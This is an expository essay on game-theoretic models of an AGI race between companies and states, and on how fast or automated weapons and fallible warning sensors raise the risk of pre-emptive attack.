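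Safety research has a similarly mixed effect. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent there is one in which the leader waits too. An improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements help, as does any improvement once both states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

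### Racing toward a goal with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that companies may race to build AGI even when it is so dangerous that reaching it has negative expected value for them. In the paper's model, each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. Companies race at an expected loss when the market is larger than a critical size. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from reaching AGI.

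Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65. A company that lets a rival win can expect −150, so it is 85 better off winning. But every company would prefer that nobody reached AGI, because each would then get zero. With these numbers, winning has a negative expected value once the chance of catastrophe is above about 9 percent. The critical market size is the number of companies at which competition pushes the risk past that point.

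Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Giving each company more resources also brings AGI sooner. Below the cutoff, the extra resources make AGI safer because companies spend part of them on safety, but above the cutoff they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and raise it in one with a few large companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

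If a company in this model can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. This doesn't fit a strict two-by-two prisoner's dilemma, in which each player goes fast whatever the other does. The companies here choose how fast to go, not just whether to race, and each is under less pressure to go fast when another slows down. But they lack a way to make the commitment believable. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this may be why AI companies ask for regulation while they spend billions on development, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each of them to give up safety.

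### Two countries and two RAND models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the race between the United States and China to four numbers. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c when AGI arrives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

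(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the speed gain, g, which equals 2 when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. If c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Country 2 slow | Country 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 slow | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 fast | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If c is above 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, and the game becomes an assurance game. Many critics of the prisoner's dilemma view think the risk is already that large.

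Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate because they fear a later response, as stock exchanges may do. But AGI would end the game, and the players don't know when it will arrive. So the model gives each country an income from ordinary AI progress in every round without AGI, and p is the chance that a round passes without it. The income is C if both countries are slow, D if both are fast, and F for a country that is fast alone.

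If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) · (g − c) < C − F.

In the example, g − c is 1, so with p = 0.9 a slow country has to earn at least 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. This is hard to achieve, because a country that builds faster will usually have better AI to sell in the meantime.

The outlook is better if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both stay slow until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5, accelerating has a higher payoff in the short run, but the threat holds both countries back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one half. If the chance is higher, AGI will probably arrive before the punishment can matter. The threat also requires each country to find out that the other has accelerated, so Abraham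 and colleagues put much of their hope in verification. With verification, countries may be able to enforce restraint by responding to each other, without an authority above them.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is more pessimistic. Root models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gets 4 if both cooperate, loses 3 if its rival sabotages it, and gains 1 by sabotaging its rival. Sabotage then yields 5 instead of 4 against a cooperative rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a hostile one. Both countries therefore choose sabotage, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had cooperated.

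Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a state would not bid for dominance if it expected rivals to disable its project. In Root's game, both sides actually carry out the sabotage. He finds that sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first all make matters worse. Abraham and colleagues found the opposite about repeated play for countries that can punish each other. In Root's game, conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential and other systemic risks that accumulate over time.

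### When the loser suffers too

Players can still end up racing when the loser would also suffer from the winner's disaster, even though this gives everyone a reason to be careful. Every model above except Root's includes such a shared disaster, so pointing to one doesn't by itself answer the prisoner's dilemma view. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing the disaster even makes things worse.

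If a disaster instead ruined only the team that caused it, the others would get 1 − e, just as they do when the winner succeeds. Winning would then be worth s − (1 − e) more than losing, instead of s·e. The same balancing of gain and loss gives a disaster risk of e − µ/n, which is e times the original risk. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 30 percent if losers escape it and 60 percent if they don't. Teams have less reason to fight for first place when losing protects them from a careless rival's disaster.

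Stafford and colleagues tried a similar change and found that their results about gaps and safety research hold whether the harm is shared or private. Sharing the harm gives competitors another reason to hurry, which is to win before a reckless rival causes a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's. In the case with no information, maximum enmity, µ = 1 and no luck, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent if both states' precautions count equally. Each state then loses just as much speed by being cautious but gets only half the benefit.

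The racing result is much more sensitive to how bad losing is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity (e) is the loss from a rival's success as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1, and with µ = 1 as many as ten teams will all take full precautions when nobody knows the teams' capabilities. People who think nobody can risk slowing down usually regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, which puts e near 1. For someone who thinks AGI might kill everyone, and that a rival's AGI would only make life worse, e is much lower. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nevertheless finds conditions under which companies would race even toward an existential catastrophe.

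The first RAND model also favours speed by assuming that one accelerating country brings the whole cost c and a second adds nothing. This is the case p2 = p1 from the first section, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. With the invented payoffs used above, where g = 2, a country would do better to stay slow against a fast rival if its own acceleration added more than 2 to the expected cost.

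Only some of the pressure to hurry comes from rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure into three parts: impatience for the benefits, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. If an enforcer ended the contest, a developer would still want its rewards soon and still wouldn't bear all the risk.

The claim that restraint needs an outside enforcer is also weaker than the claim that racing is tempting. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that can be self-enforcing, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and its rival gives up the most dangerous work. Paying the rival to stay out would not work, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and a rival that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if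 the leader cheats. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian technology to states that forgo weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and 9 have, although alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint. When the prize is very large, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large, since a rival too far behind cannot credibly threaten to rejoin the race.

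## The case that rivals would slow down if assured the other would

Some researchers think that losing control of a superintelligence would be so bad for the country that built it that each country would rather hold back as long as its rival did too. They therefore reject racing to build AI, though they agree with much of the case for it, including that the first country to build superintelligence might gain a great deal and that a country that slowed down alone might regret it. These preferences would make the race an assurance game. Each side would need good reason to believe that the other was holding back, but neither would need an authority to force it to act against its own interests.

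### Jervis and the cost of being exploited

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why states that all want peace still arm against each other. Part of his answer was the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any country with a coast.

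Jervis compared such states to the hunters in the stag hunt. Every hunter most wants a share of the stag, but one who expects a companion to run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit too. If he voices this suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to leave. States have the further problem that a government that sincerely wants restraint can't bind its successors.

Jervis thought the main driver of the security dilemma is how much a state would lose if exploited, which here means being slow while its rival is fast. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even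 if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

He also gave an example of how analysts can miss the cooperative outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to extend a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Analysed this way, an assurance game will always seem to favour speed, because the analysis omits the case in which holding back is the better choice.

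### Why superintelligence might be a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) applied this reasoning to superintelligence, calling an assurance game a "trust dilemma". They granted two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argued that these assumptions make racing dangerous even for the winner.

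A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to a superintelligence project might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The project would give a country a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and sudden improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would also have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This last danger is a weaker reason for restraint than the other two, because a leader who expected to be one of those few people might not mind.

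If the dangers are large enough, a state that trusts its rival not to build superintelligence has no reason to build it either. Babic and Wong (2026) make the broader claim that competition between the United States and China over AI in general is more like a stag hunt than a race. Their "stag" includes avoiding the reckless use of AI in conflicts, which concerns how AI systems act as well as how fast countries build them.

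*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, gives a simple payoff table for the race to build. Winning with a controlled AI is worth 1, losing to one is worth −1, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case each side gets −k. If neither builds, both get zero. One side's expected payoffs are as follows.

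| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q) − qk |
| Build | (1 − q) − qk | −qk |

If the rival builds, building is always better, by 1 − q. If the rival pauses, building is worse than pausing when qk is greater than 1 − q, or

q > 1/(1 + k).

The game is an assurance game above that value of q and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is a 10 percent chance of losing control if losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In this model that would be true only if losing control were no worse than winning is good.

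The essay assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so a second builder adds no risk, as in the first RAND model.

### When one side is ahead

The essay treats the two sides as equals, but Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
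- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and is measured against the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters.

Each state chooses a safety level of 1, which means pausing, or 0.85, which means racing with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Safety slows a state down, so racing against a paused rival is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15. If both states choose the same pace, the leader wins with probability

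1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, and both states get −C in a catastrophe. When W is 1, the loser gets zero, so catastrophe is worse than losing whenever C is above zero.

Each state has its own pair of the thresholds from the first section: a cooperation threshold, for pausing if its rival pauses, and a unilateral-break threshold, for pausing even if its rival races. If L is the state's chance of losing when both go at the same pace, and B = 0.15/σ, the thresholds are

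cooperation: C = (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1

unilateral break: C = (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1.

Both thresholds rise with L, so the laggard must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C.

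| Gap (leader's chance at equal pace) | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When two states are nearly even, both can keep racing even if they think catastrophe would be several times worse than losing. Pausing alone would cut a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, so neither is willing to pause first. A leader with a gap of 0.2 is in a much better position to do so, because it would still have a 62 percent chance of winning.

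Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two equal states could settle on a pause at C = 2, but two states with a gap of 0.1 between them can only race. The laggard would race even if the leader paused, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races. Parity therefore makes a race hard to escape once it has started, but a modest gap can rule out a pause that equal states could have kept. This differs slightly from their statement that Preemption is dominant near parity.

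In Subversion, a promise from the leader to pause would not change the laggard's choice, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause and races for that reason. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races alone. The leader still pauses because the overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if it raced too. The laggard might pause if the prize were smaller. If W fell to 0.7, for instance because the winner shared more of the benefits, the laggard would pause once C was above about 2.2 instead of 3.6.

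Uncertainty also makes restraint easier. For two equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers one threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 2.2, because a state gains less by racing when luck plays a larger part in who wins.

### How much doubt restraint survives

A state in an assurance game rarely knows what its rival will do, so it must weigh the gain from going slow when the rival also goes slow against the loss from going slow when the rival races. In the model from the first section, with D = 60, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so going slow is the better choice unless the chance that the rival races exceeds two-thirds.

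With D = 50, the payoffs are these.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A fast | 4, −4 | −2.5, −2.5 |

The gain from going slow against a slow rival is now only 1, and the loss against a fast one is 1.5, so the limit falls to 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. For any D between 40 and 80, the limit is 2 − 80/D.

At D = 50, both players still much prefer mutual slowness to mutual speed, since each would get 5 instead of −2.5. But this difference doesn't affect either player's decision, because each controls only its own choice.

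It doesn't take much doubt to reach 40 percent. Suppose A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B doesn't fear the disaster and will certainly go fast. If B does fear it, A thinks there is still a 20 percent chance that B will go fast because it suspects A. The total chance that B goes fast is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the limit. Any further doubt makes A go fast, and if B can work this out, B will go fast as well. At D = 60, the same doubts would leave both players slow.

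In the other models, too, restraint can be possible without being robust. In the essay's table, with k = 9 and a 15 percent chance of losing control, an agreement is possible but survives only up to 37 percent doubt that the other side will comply. The essay correctly notes that how bad losing is has no effect on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but it does affect how much trust is needed. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the limit on doubt would fall from 37 to 23 percent, which is Jervis's point about the cost of being exploited. For two equal states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause becomes an equilibrium at C = 1.6, but the limit is only about 21 percent at C = 2 and passes 50 percent at about C = 3.

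Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that states need less trust to hold back when mutual restraint is worth more relative to mutual racing, so verification could be far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two numbers.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

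But they also give an example that points the other way. In it, the United States is about to be able to build superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The United States sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building at 10 percent or less, because it loses everything if it is wrong about China.

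In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it far from clear that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were trying to get there first. The US government has also allowed the sale of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. Public behaviour reveals little about secret projects, but it is a reason not to treat a Chinese race as certain. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

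Governments can also try to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less to fear from pausing, and so could accept more doubt about whether the rival had paused too.

### Whether winning would be decisive

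How much a country would lose by coming second depends on what the winner could do to it. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the assumption, held by many who favour racing, that the first to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, a one-generation lead may not be enough, and the winner might have to be fifteen generations ahead. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast even a very capable AI could produce them.

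A large lead would also be hard to keep. Developers who are behind can train their systems on the leading system's outputs, and spies can steal the system itself. The paper cites a five-level security scale whose top level would protect a company against the best-resourced states, and puts AI companies at about level two or three. If theft failed, a desperate rival could turn to sabotage or a missile strike.

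The main counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. *Against racing to AGI* replies that developers would also be more likely to lose control during such rapid progress, in which case no country would have the advantage. This makes winning less attractive, but it won't reassure a government that expects its rival to keep control.

The paper summarizes its conclusion in a payoff table. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Racing therefore no longer has an advantage against a state that holds back, since both choices give 3. But against a state that races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The paper warns readers to trust only the order of the numbers, which is enough to give this result.

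The table would support restraint better if it followed the paper's argument further. If winning isn't decisive, losing isn't so bad, so the payoff of 0 for losing should be higher. If it were above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a state that races. The paper takes no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will, on the grounds that no rival is certain to.

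The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe follow largely from assuming a decisive advantage, so these doubts partly weaken their case as well as adding to it. If the advantage isn't decisive, rivals gain less from speed, but they also have less reason to attack each other, and an uncontrolled system may be less able to overpower everyone. Restraint becomes easier only if the gain from speed falls more than the expected harm.

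### What leaders believe and what they fear most

All of these models need a number for the risk, which nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent, but 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10 percent or more. Roussel and colleagues call their figure an evidence-based estimate, but the evidence is opinion, and choosing 15 percent instead of 5 or 30 is a judgement.

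For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a 5 percent risk puts the thresholds at about 2.9 and 5.2, while a 30 percent risk puts them at about 0.6 and 21. A higher risk makes a mutual pause possible sooner, but it also makes a state much less willing to pause alone. The second effect arises because the model assumes that the same number represents both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing, so a state that pauses alone against a very reckless rival is almost sure to lose. In practice, some safety work may slow a state only slightly, and some reckless shortcuts may add little speed.

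Leaders act on the risk they perceive, which may be lower than the experts' estimates. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Two governments that dismiss it will see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk. Roussel and colleagues cite signs of growing concern, including a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and the government safety institutes founded since. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about their model, they accept that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. Their model also treats each country as a single player, while a real government may care more about the next election than about a disaster that might come after it.

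Even a leader who believes the danger is real might accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they saw falling behind as unacceptable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the winner takes everything, a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has C = 0. If it is level with its rival, it will race even if it is certain the rival has paused.

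## Fast weapons and the fear of being attacked first

Armed states can also be in an assurance game over how fast their weapons act. Two states may both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, yet each would rather strike first than be struck. Each can go slow and check a warning before firing, or go fast and fire on the warning alone. A state that goes slow against a fast rival may lose the weapons it would have used to retaliate.

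### Striking first out of fear

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

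In Schelling's model, peace gives each side 1. A surprise attack gives the attacker h and the victim −h, and if both attack at once, each gets 0.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −h, h |
| A attacks | h, −h | 0, 0 |

If h is less than 1, neither side wants to attack a peaceful rival. But suppose there is a chance P that the rival will attack anyway, through a mistake or bad judgement. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so waiting is better only if

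P < 1 − h.

Peace holds up to a 50 percent chance of a mistaken attack when h = 0.5, but only up to 10 percent when h = 0.9.

In this version, fears about the other side's fears don't add to the danger, although Schelling expected them to. If both sides know both probabilities, and these are below the limit, neither has a reason to strike, and each knows that the other has none. If one side's probability is above the limit, its rival strikes to forestall it, so the first side strikes too.

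A spiral appears if fear makes people more likely to shoot by accident. For example, suppose two men each have a 5 percent chance of shooting, plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 percent. If the fraction is nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 50 percent.

Warning systems can produce the same spiral without any nervousness. A state can set its system to react to weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer real attacks but launches more often on false alarms. If the state fears an attack more, it has reason to choose a more sensitive setting. Its rival then faces a greater risk of a mistaken attack and has reason to do the same. Schelling showed that they end up in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be safer if both systems were less sensitive.

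### How private doubt spreads

Schelling assumed that each side knows exactly how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, studied rivals whose information differs slightly. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the payoff from striking first, S the payoff from being struck first, and W the payoff if both attack. If both sides know the value of peace exactly, peace is an equilibrium whenever V is at least F. If each has even slightly different private information about it, peace between equally strong sides lasts only if

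V − F > W − S.

The left side is what a state loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is what it loses by waiting while the rival attacks. With Schelling's payoffs, the condition becomes 1 − h > h, so h must be below 0.5. At h = 0.9, two perfectly informed states could keep the peace, but a little private doubt would make them fight.

Weapons that strike faster can raise F and lower S, and both changes make the condition harder to meet. More destructive weapons have a mixed effect because they also increase the attacker's own losses. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that nuclear weapons will typically deter, while less destructive weapons such as semi-automatic guns may make war more likely.

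Doubt can also start a race to build weapons. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) let each country know its own cost of arming, c, but not its rival's. A country loses d if only its rival arms, and d is larger than any possible c. A few countries have such low costs that they always arm. Let G(c) be the chance that a country's cost is c or less. However rare the countries that always arm, an arms race is certain if

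G(c) · d ≥ c for every possible c.

To see why, suppose that countries' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that d is 12, and that being the only one armed is worth 0.1. Only the 1 percent of countries with costs below 0.1 always arm. But the risk of meeting one of them leads any country with a cost below about 0.22 to arm, which brings the share to 2.2 percent. The higher risk then raises the share to 3.6 percent, and so on until every country arms. If 99 percent of countries had costs above 5, the process would stop before it reached them, because a 1 percent risk of losing 12 doesn't justify a cost of 5.

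Talks can help even if nobody can enforce an agreement. Baliga and Sjöström found that talks can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if countries that always arm are rare enough. They add that talks are not the solution if the problem is a faulty warning system, and that their result does not apply to starting a war when the advantage of striking first is large. Fast weapons can create both conditions.

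Some confrontations are more like the game of chicken. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) modelled states that seize disputed territory and dare a rival to resist. In their model, fear of the rival drives aggression when fighting causes small losses and moving first is a large advantage, but the game becomes chicken when fighting causes large losses. They note, however, that fear could drive surprise attacks that lead straight to war even when war causes very large losses.

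### What a second look is worth

Delay gives a state time to collect more evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this can help. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000, and each of the state's sensors is right 99 percent of the time whether or not there is an attack. A million such checks would include 100 attacks and 999,900 cases with no attack.

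| Independent sensors, all giving an alarm | Cases with a real attack | Cases with no attack | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | about 99% |

Each alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by 99, because an alarm is 99 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so one alarm raises them only to about 1 to 101.

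In Schelling's model, a state should strike once the chance that its rival is attacking exceeds 1 − h. With h = 0.9, this threshold is 10 percent, so the state waits after one alarm and strikes after two, and about half of those strikes would be mistakes. If surprise attacks by either side worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 55 percent and the state would wait for a third alarm. Schelling therefore argued that a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise a rival, or even by paying for the rival's warning system.

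Most of the benefit of waiting comes from cases where a second sensor gives no alarm. After a false alarm, a second independent sensor gives no alarm 99 times in 100, and the chance of a real attack then falls back to 1 in 10,000. This matters most in a crisis. If the chance of attack was already 1 in 100, a single alarm would raise it to 50 percent, enough to make the state with h = 0.9 strike. If a second sensor then gave no alarm, the chance would fall back to 1 in 100.

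### Sensors that fail together

These calculations assume that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that sets off all three, such as a fault in shared software. Three false alarms would then occur together about 100 times in a million checks instead of once, and three alarms would mean only a 49 percent chance of a real attack. Adding more sensors would hardly help if the same fault set them off too. If half of the false alarms had a shared cause, three alarms would mean only a 2 percent chance of attack.

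AI could make shared mistakes more common if armed forces pass the readings from many sensors through one model, or through several models trained on similar data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that training is particularly hard because there are no examples of a pre-emptive nuclear attack to learn from. A model could at best flag unusual activity. An enemy could also craft false data to fool it, and several sensors that rely on it could then fail at once.

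Human reports can share mistakes too. In the late Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer program called VRYAN to warn of the need for a pre-emptive nuclear strike. KGB officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Hundreds of these reports might provide little more evidence than one, but the program's output reinforced the leaders' fears.

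In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system mistakenly registered five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, saw the words "launch" and "missile strike" flashing on a screen, and the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should have shown only the flash the satellite had measured, so that Petrov could interpret it himself.

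### When a rival's weapons get faster

When a rival's weapons get faster, a state has less time to check whether an attack is real, even if its sensors are as good as before. Suppose a state would lose its missiles 20 minutes after the first sign of an attack and needs 5 minutes to order and carry out a launch. That leaves 15 minutes to check, enough for three sensors that take 5 minutes each. If the rival's new weapons arrive in 12 minutes, only 7 minutes remain, enough for one sensor. With the same prior chance of 1 in 10,000, the state must now decide when it is 1 percent sure of an attack instead of 99 percent sure.

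Automating the launch would leave the full 12 minutes for checking, enough for two sensors. But it would remove the minutes in which a person could still refuse an order or notice a mistake. The rival would also have to worry about what might set off the automatic launch.

Horowitz and colleagues expect such pressure even from non-nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and could push fighting to what the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work called "machine speed". A nuclear state that feared losing its missiles before it could respond might automate more of the launch process, keep its forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide on launches, or plan to strike first. Each of these would shorten the time its rival could safely wait.

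States that doubt their weapons would survive an attack have the most reason to accept these risks. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more that their warning systems would miss a disarming attack. In Schelling's terms, the second fear is a reason to make warning systems more sensitive. This fear can be dangerous even if it is exaggerated. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that autonomous drones could track and destroy an entire fleet of missile submarines, because they would need enormous numbers of sensors and reliable underwater communication. But a government that believed its submarines were vulnerable might still put its forces on higher alert.

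The race to build AI could increase this pressure to make weapons act faster. Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk: a country could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. They argue that racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because AI systems are much harder to count than missiles. A state might not even know that a rival's secret cyberattack had disabled some of its defences, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

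Two automated systems can also escalate a conflict that neither government wants. Suppose two states use programs that answer each cyberattack with one 1.5 times as strong. The tenth reply is about 58 times as strong as the original attack. At one reply per second, this takes ten seconds, less time than a person needs to read the first alert. If each reply were 0.8 times as strong as the attack before it, the tenth would be about 11% as strong as the original, and the exchange would die out.

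The first signal in such an exchange might be a software error, or the work of a third party that hacked one state's system and used it to attack the other. Horowitz and colleagues call the second case catalytic escalation. One precaution is to let programs block traffic or disconnect infected machines immediately, but require a person to approve any counterattack. Blocking does little harm to a rival, so it is less likely to trigger a response from the rival's program. Waiting for approval would hurt a state more if the delay made a counterattack useless. That is less likely in cyber conflict than in a missile exchange, provided the state's own systems survive the first attack.

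### When speed gives people more time

Faster machines can also leave people more time to think. If automation cuts the time needed to process sensor data from 6 minutes to 1, leaders gain 5 minutes to decide. Horowitz and colleagues see similar benefits in faster communications, since leaders can wait longer if they know their orders will get through. But the extra time helps only if governments use it for checking. They could instead decide as quickly as before and launch 5 minutes sooner.

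The clearest way to gain time is to make weapons able to survive an attack. Schelling called the nuclear balance stable only when neither side can attack first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. A state whose weapons can survive can wait out a doubtful warning, because it could still retaliate if the warning was real. Uncrewed aircraft might help, since they can stay in the air for days. But a state could lose control of them, which Horowitz and colleagues consider a serious danger if the aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

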